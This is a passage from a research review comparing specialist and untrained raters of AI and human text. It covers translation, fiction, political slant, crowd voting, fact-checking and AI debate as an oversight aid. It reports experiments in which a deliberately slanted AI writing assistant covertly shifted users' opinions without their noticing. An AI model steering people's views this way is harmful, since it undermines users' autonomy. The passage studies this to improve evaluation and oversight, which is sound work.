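These odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are because they square the odds. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers' ratios as "six- to eight-fold preferences for human excerpts", but the writers chose the human excerpt 73% of the time and the AI excerpt 27%, a little under three to one. The groups still had opposite preferences, and the general readers' mild preference for AI excerpts was far too consistent across thousands of judgments to be chance.

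The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. Readers compared passages from these models with the same human passages. The percentages in the table are how often readers chose the AI passage, as implied by the odds ratios.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, before fine-tuning | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
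| Quality, after fine-tuning | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Match to author's style, before | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Match to author's style, after | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, so the trained writers had been reacting to habits of AI prose that general readers did not mind, rather than favouring human work regardless of quality. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers liked passages less the more easily an AI-text detector recognised them. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards.

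The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On quality, their agreement coefficient was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 afterwards, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. Some of this gap may be due to effort, since the trained writers earned $75 for ten comparisons and the general readers about $15 an hour. But the study dropped general readers who rushed and required everyone to explain their choices in writing. Much of the general readers' disagreement probably came from differences in taste.

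The trained writers could agree closely and still be wrong. They came from similar programmes, which may have taught them similar tastes, and they had written the human passages themselves, although none of them judged their own. A literary magazine would have good reason to follow their judgment, but a company writing for the general public might prefer the general readers' judgment, even though it would need many more of them to get a stable result. The same choice arises with political answers when raters disagree about tone or style, but raters can check Answer A's false claim about the law against the statute.

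### Translation and the marking of errors

Raters can check a translation against the original text, and translation has the longest record of comparing professional and untrained raters. In 2017 Castilho and colleagues found that, across 11 languages, crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did and corrected very little, according to the summary in Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*.

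This leniency affected a prominent claim by Microsoft researchers in 2018 that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. The claim relied on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank the translations again. The professionals ranked the human translations clearly ahead. The language-technology researchers saw a smaller gap, which was not statistically significant, and agreed with one another less (a coefficient of 0.130, against 0.254 for the professionals).

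The pattern does not hold everywhere, and the groups in these studies were tiny. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) compared ratings of human and machine translations. For German into English, two translators preferred the human version, while the one non-translator preferred the machine's by 66% to 19%. For English into Russian, translators and non-translators both preferred the human version. For English into German, one translator leaned towards the human version and the other towards the machine's.

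Changing the task can matter as much as changing the raters. Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators whether a machine or human translation was more accurate. The translators had no clear preference when they saw single sentences (49.5% for the machine and 41.4% for the human), but preferred the human version by 52% to 37% when they saw whole articles. A team that hires specialists but shows them too little text may wrongly conclude that specialists add nothing.

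*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), the largest of the older comparisons, also changed how the field measures quality. Professional translators highlighted every error in a passage, up to five, and gave each one a severity and a type, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or awkward style. A major error added 5 points to the passage's score, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a passage too garbled to analyse scored 25. Lower scores are better. A passage with one major mistranslation and two minor style errors would score 7. The researchers chose the weight of 5 because it gave a stable ranking of systems while still separating them, so it does not measure how much a major error harms a reader.

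For comparison, crowd raters and a separate group of professionals scored the same translations from 0 to 6 on a simple scale. For Chinese into English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second, and the crowd's favourite seventh. For English into German, the professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine translation. The crowd ranked one of those three, a deliberately free paraphrase, fifth. Freitag and colleagues take this as a sign that crowds prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

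The crowd's scores were also closer together than the professionals'. For English into German, the translations the crowd rated best and worst were 0.46 points apart, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. Each passage had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. This made the crowd's averages noisier, but the noise does not explain why they were so close.

Two different groups of professionals, one marking errors and the other using the simple scale, ranked the systems in nearly the same order. This agreement rules out the quirks of one small panel as the explanation for the ranking, but not a bias that professional translators share. Freitag and colleagues call the error marks a "platinum standard", but the marks are still professional opinion. Unlike a score, though, each mark points to particular words, so anyone who reads both languages can judge whether the complaint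 is fair.

The same method would work for answer A. A rater could highlight the claim that federal law bars soldiers from the border and mark it as a major factual error, and anyone could check the claim against the statute. The rater could also highlight "invasion", but the developer would first have to decide whether a loaded term counts as a major error, a minor one or none.

### What translation evaluation does now

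The field has since settled on a less detailed form of error marking. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) hosts its main annual comparison of systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional raters in 2025 marked errors as minor or major and then gave an overall score. They recorded error types for only two language pairs. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a newer form in which raters see several translations of the same document together. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the 2026 evaluation collected 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems, none labelled by type.

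The number of errors found depends heavily on who does the marking. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of raters on translations from English into Russian. Professional translators marked an average of 4.66 errors per passage, fluent speakers without translation training marked 3.34, and the raters in WMT's 2024 evaluation marked 0.65. The fluent speakers and the WMT raters followed nearly identical instructions, so the gap between them came mostly from who the raters were and how long they spent. The fluent speakers took a median of about two and a half minutes per passage, and the WMT raters took 34 seconds.

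The professionals' ratings also show how much machine translation has improved since Freitag and colleagues' study. The professionals scored the two best systems above the human translation for accuracy, but scored the human translation highest for fluency.

A larger number of marks may include more quibbles, and the researchers concede that nobody can measure the quality of the marking objectively. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) went further and checked each group's marks on 600 translations against those of other professionals. For the results in this table, the professionals and the fluent speakers saw two translations of each passage side by side.

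| | Professional translators | Fluent speakers | WMT raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of another professional's errors also marked | 46.8% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| The same, for serious errors only | 65.3% | 55.7% | 26.6% |
| Same choice of better translation | 75.3% | 68.0% | 42.7% |
| Median time per passage | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | about 1 minute |
| Cost of 10,000 passages | $48,920 | $6,500 | not reported |

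Even with the same training and plenty of time, one professional marked only 46.8% of the errors that another did. Professionals agreed much more on serious errors and on which translation was better. The WMT raters' 42.7% is worse than a coin toss, probably because raters who mark few errors often leave two translations tied.

The fluent speakers came close to matching the professionals for less than a seventh of the cost. Unlike an ordinary crowd, they had passed an English test and received the same training materials as the professionals. They marked only 31.8% of the errors that professionals marked when they saw one translation, and did better when they saw two. A combination of three language models marked 60.3% of those errors for about $1,720. These figures measure agreement with professional opinion, so a real error that most professionals overlook would not count.

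A team rating political answers could run a similar trial before hiring specialists for regular work. Four specialists and four of its current raters would judge the same few hundred answers and highlight each fault they find. Having four raters in each group lets the team see whether raters disagree more across groups than within them. The team can then check the disputed factual claims against statutes, official records and other documents. If the documents mostly support the specialists, the current raters are missing real errors. If most of the disputes concern tone or emphasis, the team has to decide whose standard the model should follow before it can say whether specialists are worth the money.

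## What untrained readers miss and over-report in political text

An answer can be true in every sentence and still favour one side through its wording or its choice of facts. Raters can look up whether federal law bars soldiers from the border, but no document can settle whether "invasion" is a fair word for the people crossing it. Most research on whether ordinary readers notice this kind of framing uses news articles, which resemble a chatbot's political answers in tone but come from outlets with known leanings.

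### How a true sentence can favour one side

*The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on slanted news and sorts out its many overlapping terms. Loaded words are the most familiar device. One side of the immigration debate uses "invasion", and a reader who has only heard that side may not know that a neutral alternative exists. Readers may also miss the slant when a writer moves from an act to a character trait. "A is punching B" describes an event, while "A is aggressive" passes a judgment that the event may not support.

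Slant in verbs and hedges is harder to spot. "The minister pointed out that crossings had fallen" implies that they had, while "the minister claimed" casts doubt on it and "the minister said" is neutral. A hedge such as "may have fallen" makes the statement less definite. A reader has to know how good the evidence is to judge whether the wording is fair, because "claimed" suits a doubtful statistic but not one that official records confirm.

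Writers can also slant a text by choosing which facts to include. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) examines how Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post covered the same 100 events. In one, Democratic presidential candidates demanded the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Fox News added that several candidates had used petitions about the report to collect supporters' email addresses. That detail would be unremarkable in an article about campaign methods, but here it makes the demand look self-serving. To notice the slant, a reader needs to know what the story is about, and preferably what other accounts contain. The same knowledge can help a reader notice an omission.

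Some terms have a second meaning for insiders. Most readers take "globalist" to mean a supporter of free trade and international institutions, but some antisemites use it to mean Jews. To spot the second meaning, readers need to be familiar with the people who use it, and general education is little help.

The choice of what information to include may slant political text more than loaded words do, though loaded words get most of the attention. Fan and colleagues' two annotators marked 1,727 slanted passages in 300 articles. About 72% slanted the story through the information they included, and 28% through wording. Almost half of the slanted information was inside quotations, where a journalist can let somebody else make the point. The proportions may differ for chatbots, but a developer that asks its raters only about loaded words could miss most of the slant.

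Even these annotators, who studied each set of three articles closely, agreed poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fan and colleagues found that the two people's marks overlapped at 0.34 for slanted information and 0.14 for slanted wording. The annotators then discussed their differences and settled on a joint list, which matched each person's original marks at 0.70 for information and 0.56 for wording. A list built from two people's marks will always resemble each of them more than they resemble each other, so the rise doesn't by itself show that discussion works, though Fan and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. Keeping everything that either annotator had marked, with no discussion, would have scored about 0.75 and 0.70, assuming that each marked a similar amount.

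The content of the discussions is better evidence of their value. Annotators found that they had sometimes marked policies they disliked as slant. A liberal annotator, for example, might treat a factual statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as a negative portrayal. Annotators also checked disputed details against the other two articles and usually accepted a detail as relevant if another outlet had included it. A developer could use the same check by showing raters several answers to the same prompt.

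### Crowd workers and trained annotators on the same 1,700 sentences

The clearest comparison of untrained and trained readers comes from two datasets that share 1,700 sentences from American news articles. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *MBIC*, collected the sentences and had 784 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label them. Each worker read 20 sentences, marked any words that introduced bias, and then judged each sentence biased or impartial. Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, gave the same sentences to eight people they call experts, master's students trained to recognise biased wording.

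| | Crowd workers (MBIC) | Trained students (BABE) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters per sentence | 10 | 8 |
| Agreement on whether a sentence is biased | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Agreement on whether it is opinion or fact | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Sentences that a majority called biased | 59.9% | 43.9% |
| Sentences that a majority called unbiased | 31.4% | 47.1% |
| Words counted as biased | 3,283 | 1,530 |

The untrained crowd workers called many more sentences biased than the trained students did, and marked more than twice as many words. The MBIC paper gives a slightly lower count for the crowd, 3,018 words, which is still about double the students' count. The counting rules do not explain the gap, since a word needed marks from similar shares of each group, four of the ten crowd workers (40%) or three of the eight students (37.5%).

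The crowd's verdicts were noisier than the students' as well as harsher, judging by the agreement coefficients of 0.21 for the crowd and 0.39 for the students. If about half of all verdicts are "biased", two people who guess will agree 50% of the time. A coefficient of 0.21 then corresponds to agreement about 60% of the time, and 0.39 to about 70%. A lower threshold for calling a sentence biased, in the sense used in signal detection theory, would not explain this gap by itself. In a standard statistical model of such judgments, a group with a lower threshold that was as consistent as the students would still have scored about 0.39. Telling the workers to call fewer sentences biased would therefore have fixed only the harshness.

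Some of the noise may come from the 784 workers each having their own idea of how much slant is too much, whereas the eight students labelled every sentence and discussed their work with the researchers. Political differences also contributed, because MBIC's workers agreed more with people who shared their politics, especially among liberals, who made up most of the sample.

The payment scheme may have increased the number of words that workers marked. Workers earned a small bonus for each word that at least one other worker also marked, and paid a small penalty for each word that only they marked. Nine other people read the same sentence, so marking any emotive word would usually have earned the bonus. A developer that uses a similar bonus would be paying its raters to guess what others will mark.

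None of this proves the students were right. Eight people trained on the same guidelines can make the same mistakes, and the BABE team discarded labels that annotators could not justify in discussion, which may have raised agreement further. The totals don't show which sentences the two groups disagreed about, but a gap of 16 percentage points means the crowd called at least 272 sentences biased that the students did not. An independent panel could judge a sample of those sentences to find out whether the crowd was over-reporting or the students had learned to overlook slant.

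Over-reporting would also harm training. If raters marked down every answer with a vivid or critical phrase, a reward model would learn to score bland answers higher, and an answer that accurately called a massacre a massacre might score below one that called it an incident.

### When readers miss more than they over-report

Readers in a more recent experiment made the opposite mistake, missing most of the biased words. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, 214 Americans clicked on the words they considered biased in short news statements about abortion. On average, they found 32% of the words that three researchers had marked as biased, and 76% of the words they clicked matched the researchers' marks.

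The raters' different standards help reconcile the two results. In the newer study, all three researchers marked 119 of 1,134 words as biased, and two of them marked a further 97, which they settled by discussion. The biased share was therefore between 10% and 19%, whereas the BABE students marked fewer than 3% of words. Differences between the texts explain some of the gap, but the researchers also marked whole phrases, such as "Team Blue made a risky bet". A reader who marked 6% of the words in a text would seem far too suspicious by a standard as strict as BABE's, but would seem to miss most of the bias by the newer one.

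A team therefore has to decide how slanted wording must be to count as a fault before it can say whether its raters over-report or under-report slant. The three researchers themselves disagreed about some cases. In a sentence about "a curdling economy", two of them marked "curdling" at first, and the third accepted it only after discussion. Their agreement coefficient was 0.47 overall and 0.61 for the two most experienced, so a developer should expect disputed cases even among specialists.

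Participants also seem to have confused bias with emotion. Their ratings of how biased and how emotional a statement was correlated at 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. A reader who relies on emotional tone will tend to over-report bias in vivid but fair wording and miss it in calm but unfair wording. "Officials claimed" and the fact about the email addresses, for example, have hardly any emotional charge.

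### Reading a position into an ambiguous sentence

Readers can also see a political position in a sentence that doesn't state one. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and about 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short statements on four issues and said whether the party was in favour, against, or took no position. Half saw an explicit statement, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult". The others saw an ambiguous one, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". The researchers also replaced the party's name with an X in some statements.

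Almost everyone understood the explicit statements. Most people inferred a position from the ambiguous ones, usually a negative one. Under a strict rule this is a mistake, because a sentence that gives no direction for policy takes no position. The researchers also tried a lenient rule, which they had not planned in advance. It accepted a reasonable inference for three of the four ambiguous statements.

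The experiment's main purpose was to find out whether readers' politics and knowledge affected their answers:

- **Ideology** had almost no overall effect. In the Netherlands, each extra step of distance between a participant's politics and the party's changed the chance of a correct answer by about 0.2 percentage points. On ambiguous Dutch statements, people far from the party were up to 10 points more accurate under the strict rule, although the researchers had predicted that distance would make them less accurate. On the American ones, accuracy fell with distance by about 5 points, but only under the lenient rule.
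- **Political knowledge** had mixed effects. Better-informed people were more often correct in the Netherlands and less often correct in the United States.
- **Hiding the party's name** did not reduce the influence of ideology in either country. It reduced the influence of knowledge only in the Netherlands, and only under the lenient rule.

Van der Velden and colleagues overstate these results. In the abstract, they write that characteristics such as ideology or knowledge can interfere with judgments of political positions. In the conclusion, they say they found no overall support for their predictions about who would over-interpret ambiguous statements, but then describe "a clear effect of political knowledge". The experiment gives much stronger evidence for an effect of ambiguity than for an effect of the reader's politics.

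Hiding the party's name may still be useful for ambiguous text. In an unplanned analysis, ambiguity lowered the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points when participants saw the name and by 30 points when they did not. The share of people who read a position into an ambiguous statement fell less when the name was hidden, from 85% to 80%. Because the analysis was unplanned, the result needs to be replicated, but a developer could easily test it by replacing party names in some of its own items.

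Van der Velden and colleagues also distinguish between studying what a writer has said and studying how an audience takes it. To study the writer's position, a team can set a strict rule and train people to follow it. An audience's impression has no single correct label, and studying it requires readers who resemble the audience. A developer faces the same choice when its model writes that many immigrants are crossing the border. A trained rater can say whether the sentence breaks the developer's rules, but only a varied group of ordinary readers can show how many people will take it as hostile to immigration.

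### The reader's own politics

Ideology seems to matter more when raters judge whether a text is fair. In the visual-indicators experiment, both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from neutral ones when a statement matched their own politics. Liberals also rated such statements as more biased overall than moderates did, but had trouble identifying the biased words. Readers may not notice biased phrases they hear every day from their own side, even when they sense that the text is slanted.

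Readers can also see bias that is not there. Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues describe the hostile media phenomenon, in which opposing groups each rate the same article as biased against them. Because of both tendencies, a mostly liberal pool will probably overlook some liberal phrasing and over-report some conservative phrasing, and a mostly conservative pool will do the reverse. Adding more raters with the same politics makes their shared error look more certain.

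Both studies of biased words had more liberal than conservative participants, and the visual-indicators team considered its conservative sample too small for clear conclusions about conservatives. Participants in the Dutch and American experiment answered a narrower question about what a party wanted, which leaves less room for sympathy to affect the answer. A team can therefore ask raters narrow questions, such as whether an answer attributes a claim to anyone, before asking whether the answer is fair.

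### Coded language and the majority vote

There is much less evidence on coded political language. Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate category for it. The closest is connotation, the feelings and associations a word carries beyond its literal meaning. But a coded term works because most readers miss its associations, unlike those of "invasion", which most readers sense.

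One result from van der Velden and colleagues hints at how much a reader's background knowledge can add. When an X replaced the party's name, "X say many immigrants are crossing our borders" was the only ambiguous statement that participants generally took to express no position. When the name was visible, they read the statement as opposing immigration, apparently because they knew who was speaking. However, in the researchers' separate analysis of the immigration items, participants over-interpreted more when the name was hidden, so this is weak evidence. The result also concerns an inference that anyone who follows politics could make, which is much easier than recognising a code.

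Even without better evidence, simple arithmetic shows why ordinary crowd methods are likely to lose coded terms. Suppose that 10% of crowd workers know the second meaning of a term and always mark it, and that nobody else does. Under MBIC's rule, at least four of ten workers must mark a word before it counts. The chance of this is

P(at least 4 of 10) = 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) − P(3) ≈ 1 − 0.35 − 0.39 − 0.19 − 0.06 ≈ 0.01

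where P(k) is the probability that exactly k of the ten workers know the term. The dataset would record the term as neutral about 99 times in 100. More than a third of all workers would have to know it before it had an even chance of counting. The payment scheme would make things worse, since a worker who recognised the term would have a 39% chance of being the only one of the ten and would then pay a penalty for being right.

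Hiring more crowd workers does not help if the rule still requires 40% of them to agree. The developer has to treat a single well-explained mark as a reason to look further. It could send the term to someone who knows the community, such as a researcher who studies extremist forums or a person the language targets, and ask for examples of the term in use.

Someone who spends all day reading antisemitic forums may also over-report, for example by reading an economist's use of "globalist" as code. A fair test of coded language would include the same word in innocent contexts, so that the team can measure false alarms as well as hits. The test would also need regular updates, because people have a reason to change their codes once outsiders understand them.

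### People who write with a slanted assistant

Experiments with AI writing tools show that people can easily miss slant when they are not looking for it. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had more than 1,500 people write about a debatable topic, some with an assistant that favoured one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), participants were twice as likely to write in agreement with the assistant, and most did not notice its bias.

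*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by some of the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an autocomplete tool that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position than those of people who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions.

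A follow-up with 1,097 people recorded their opinions weeks before the writing task, so it could measure how far each person moved. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the tool again moved towards its position, while those of the comparison group did not. Most users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the tool had influenced them. Mor Naaman, who worked on the experiments, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

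These people were writing essays, not checking for bias, so their failure to notice it doesn't show how well they would have done if asked. But a rater who picks the more helpful of two answers, and isn't told to look for slant, is in a similar position. A rater who reads hundreds of answers with the same lean might also come to see that lean as normal. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so they can't show whether this happens over months of work.

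People may leave an AI's wording unchanged even when it describes their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions as ratings, notes or paragraphs, and a language model turned these into a new paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and half of the edited paragraphs stayed at least 96% similar to the original. Many of the paragraphs may have been accurate enough to leave alone, but people may also have accepted fluent text that did not quite say what they meant. A developer that judges quality by users' edits could not tell these two cases apart.

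### Warnings and worked examples

In the autocomplete experiments, warning participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling them immediately afterwards. Warnings may work better when people know they are arguing with a machine. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received the stronger of two treatments rated a chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions and trusted chatbots slightly less in general. Such a warning may make raters suspicious of every answer, which would increase both hits and false alarms.

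Showing readers specific examples seems more promising. The visual-indicators experiment compared six aids. Participants first read nine statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter with one of the aids, then looked for biased words in six new statements about abortion without it. Two of the aids made a difference:

| | Share of biased words found | Share of marks that were right |
|---|---|---|
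| No aid | 25% | 77% |
| Biased words highlighted in the text | 37% | 82% |
| Gauge showing low, medium or high bias | 38% | 76% |

The highlights raised d′, the measure of how well people tell biased words from neutral ones, by 0.25, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The gauge had no reliable effect on d′, so it probably led people to mark more words without making them better at telling which were biased. A rating of the outlet's politics, a display of emotional tone, a trust score and a plain bar without the three labels had no reliable effect on either measure. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to rule out small benefits.

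The same three researchers made both the highlights and the answer key, so participants may partly have been learning those researchers' taste. This is an advantage for a developer that wants raters to apply its own standard. A set of marked examples costs little, and a team could try it before paying for specialists. The set should include fair but vivid sentences with nothing highlighted, so that raters also learn what not to mark. But people who had seen the highlights still missed 63% of the biased words, and highlighting cannot mark a fact that the writer left out.

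## When crowds or assisted non-specialists are good enough

Marked examples are one cheap alternative to hiring specialists. A developer can also ask several ordinary raters about each answer and use the majority rating, or give its raters an AI assistant. Crowds have matched specialists on some political tasks and fallen short on others that look similar, and results with AI assistants have been more uneven.

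### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that 11 raters judge whether a claim is true. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if at least six raters are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of 11. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. A majority of 101 such raters would be right 98% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

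Adding raters therefore amplifies whatever tendency the pool already has. People guessing between true and false would be right half the time, so a pool that does clearly worse probably shares an error. For example, many Americans may half remember a law that keeps soldiers out of police work, and so accept answer A's false claim that federal law bars soldiers from the border.

Raters can share errors that their average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose half the claims are easy and half are misleading, and each rater is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. Each rater's average accuracy is then 60%. A majority vote of 11 raters gets nearly every easy claim right but only about 8% of the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is 54%, which is worse than a single rater's. This is another reason to measure accuracy separately for each kind of fault.

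Voting also helps less when raters tend to go wrong on the same items. If all 11 check a claim on the same unreliable web page, they are in effect one rater. For averaged scores, a standard formula gives the number of independent raters that a crowd is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.2, 11 raters are equivalent to about 3.7 independent ones, and no crowd, however large, is equivalent to more than five.

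Majority voting makes real crowds more accurate, but by much less than it could in theory. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowd raters check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If every sentence had been equally hard, the majority of five independent raters would have been right about 90% of the time, a gain more than twice as large.

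### Coding party manifestos

Political scientists have long relied on specialists to read party manifestos and record where each party stands. *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a crowd could do this work, using the 18,263 sentences in 18 British manifestos from 1987 to 2010.

The best-known scheme for this job sorts each sentence into one of 56 categories, and even specialists apply it inconsistently. Benoit and colleagues replaced it with two simple steps. Readers first decided whether a sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither. They then rated economic sentences on a five-point scale from very left to very right, and social sentences on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Crowd workers saw the sentences in random order, with two sentences of context on either side, and weren't told which manifesto each came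 from.

Four to six political scientists and graduate students followed the same instructions, and 1,488 crowd workers in 49 countries supplied 215,107 judgments. The two groups placed the manifestos in nearly the same positions. Their agreement was 0.95 for economic policy and 0.84 for social policy, on a coefficient for which 1 means identical scores.

They reached this agreement even though all six specialists chose the same policy area for only about 35% of the sentences in the manifestos from 1987 and 1997. Disagreements over single sentences averaged out because a manifesto has about 1,000 of them. Five crowd judgments per sentence, or about 5,000 per manifesto, gave stable results, though the crowd needed about 15 per sentence to be as precise as the whole panel of specialists.

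Benoit and colleagues warn that shorter documents would probably need more judgments per sentence. A chatbot's answer might have ten sentences, and five judgments of each would give only 50 in total, so the random error would be roughly ten times as large as for a manifesto. The method is therefore better suited to measuring a model's slant over thousands of answers than to scoring a single answer.

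The crowd was also fast. In a separate study of immigration policy, workers coded the 2010 manifestos of eight British parties in five hours for $360. Their results correlated at 0.96 with a survey of specialists. But the eight included the far-right British National Party and the Greens, which are easy to tell apart, so the correlation is weak evidence that the crowd can make finer distinctions.

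To start work, these workers had to label eight of ten known-answer sentences correctly, and they lost access to the job if their score on later ones fell below 80%. In earlier trials, a test like this improved the results, but a harder one did not improve them further. The specialists had been unanimous on every known-answer sentence, so the test could not detect a shared error on disputed sentences.

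The task also suited a crowd because parties state their positions openly in manifestos, so workers needed little outside knowledge. Crowds did worse at labelling biased wording, where each worker had to decide how much slant counted as bias.

### Checking news stories

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, found that laypeople did well at judging whether news stories were true, even though this usually requires facts that the story does not contain. The study used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out as possibly needing a fact-check. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to 30 minutes. The laypeople were 1,128 Americans, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The researchers averaged these ratings over crowds that balanced Democrats and Republicans.

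The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When laypeople could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight laypeople correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professionals.

That comparison is generous to the crowd. An average of three fact-checkers contains less noise than one fact-checker's ratings, so it is easier to correlate with. If the fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, the 22 laypeople's average correlation with a single fact-checker would be

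0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.57

which is slightly below the 0.62 that the fact-checkers achieved with one another. It is still a remarkable result for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, and ten of them cost only about $0.90 per article.

The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers as well on political articles as on others. The fact-checkers agreed less with one another on politics (0.56, against 0.69 on other topics), which is partly why the crowd's agreement with them came closer to their own agreement with one another there. A crowd of 26 correctly classified 83% of the articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of the rest.

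Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less favourable result in *Moderating with the Mob*. They chose 135 popular articles from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-aligned outlets with a record of publishing false stories. About 90 Americans and a group of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. In *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), the researchers report that a single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. With simple voting rules, no crowd did better than 64%, even one made up only of people who knew a lot about politics. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for the professionals on the same articles.

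Godel and colleagues point to three differences between the studies:

- Facebook's articles included some from mainstream publishers, which ordinary people seem to judge more accurately.
- Many of those articles were months or years old, so the facts were well established.
- Allen's participants read a headline and one sentence, while Godel's received the whole article.

The first two factors are consistent with how majority voting works. If a story is old, many raters may already have heard the correct version, which raises their individual accuracy above 50%. If it is a day old and comes from an outlet that specialises in false stories, raters have little evidence except a text written to persuade them, and they are more likely to be wrong in the same direction. The studies differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most.

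An AI answer about a recent political event is more like Godel's articles than Allen's, because it has no publisher to judge it by and possibly nobody has checked the facts yet. The law in answer A is an easier case because it dates from 1878.

### Help from a critique or a debate

An AI assistant can write a critique, which lists possible faults in an answer. Two models can also debate by arguing for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

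Researchers often use "sandwiching" to test how well a model can help non-specialists. They choose questions on which the model knows more than the non-specialists but less than specialists. The non-specialists answer with the model's help, and the researchers grade their work against the specialists' answers, which the non-specialists never see. The help is useful if people do better with it than they or the model would do alone.

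Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's word on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model does not.

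Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In both studies, judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single consultant argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In this comparison, the debaters and consultants were people in Michael's study and language models in Khan's. Khan's team also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate. However, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on.

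Newer studies with human judges have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The table compares accuracy with and without an aid. For Rahman and Carro, "without" means the same people's answers before they got the aid, and for Jain and Recchia it means a separate group.

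| Study and aid | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
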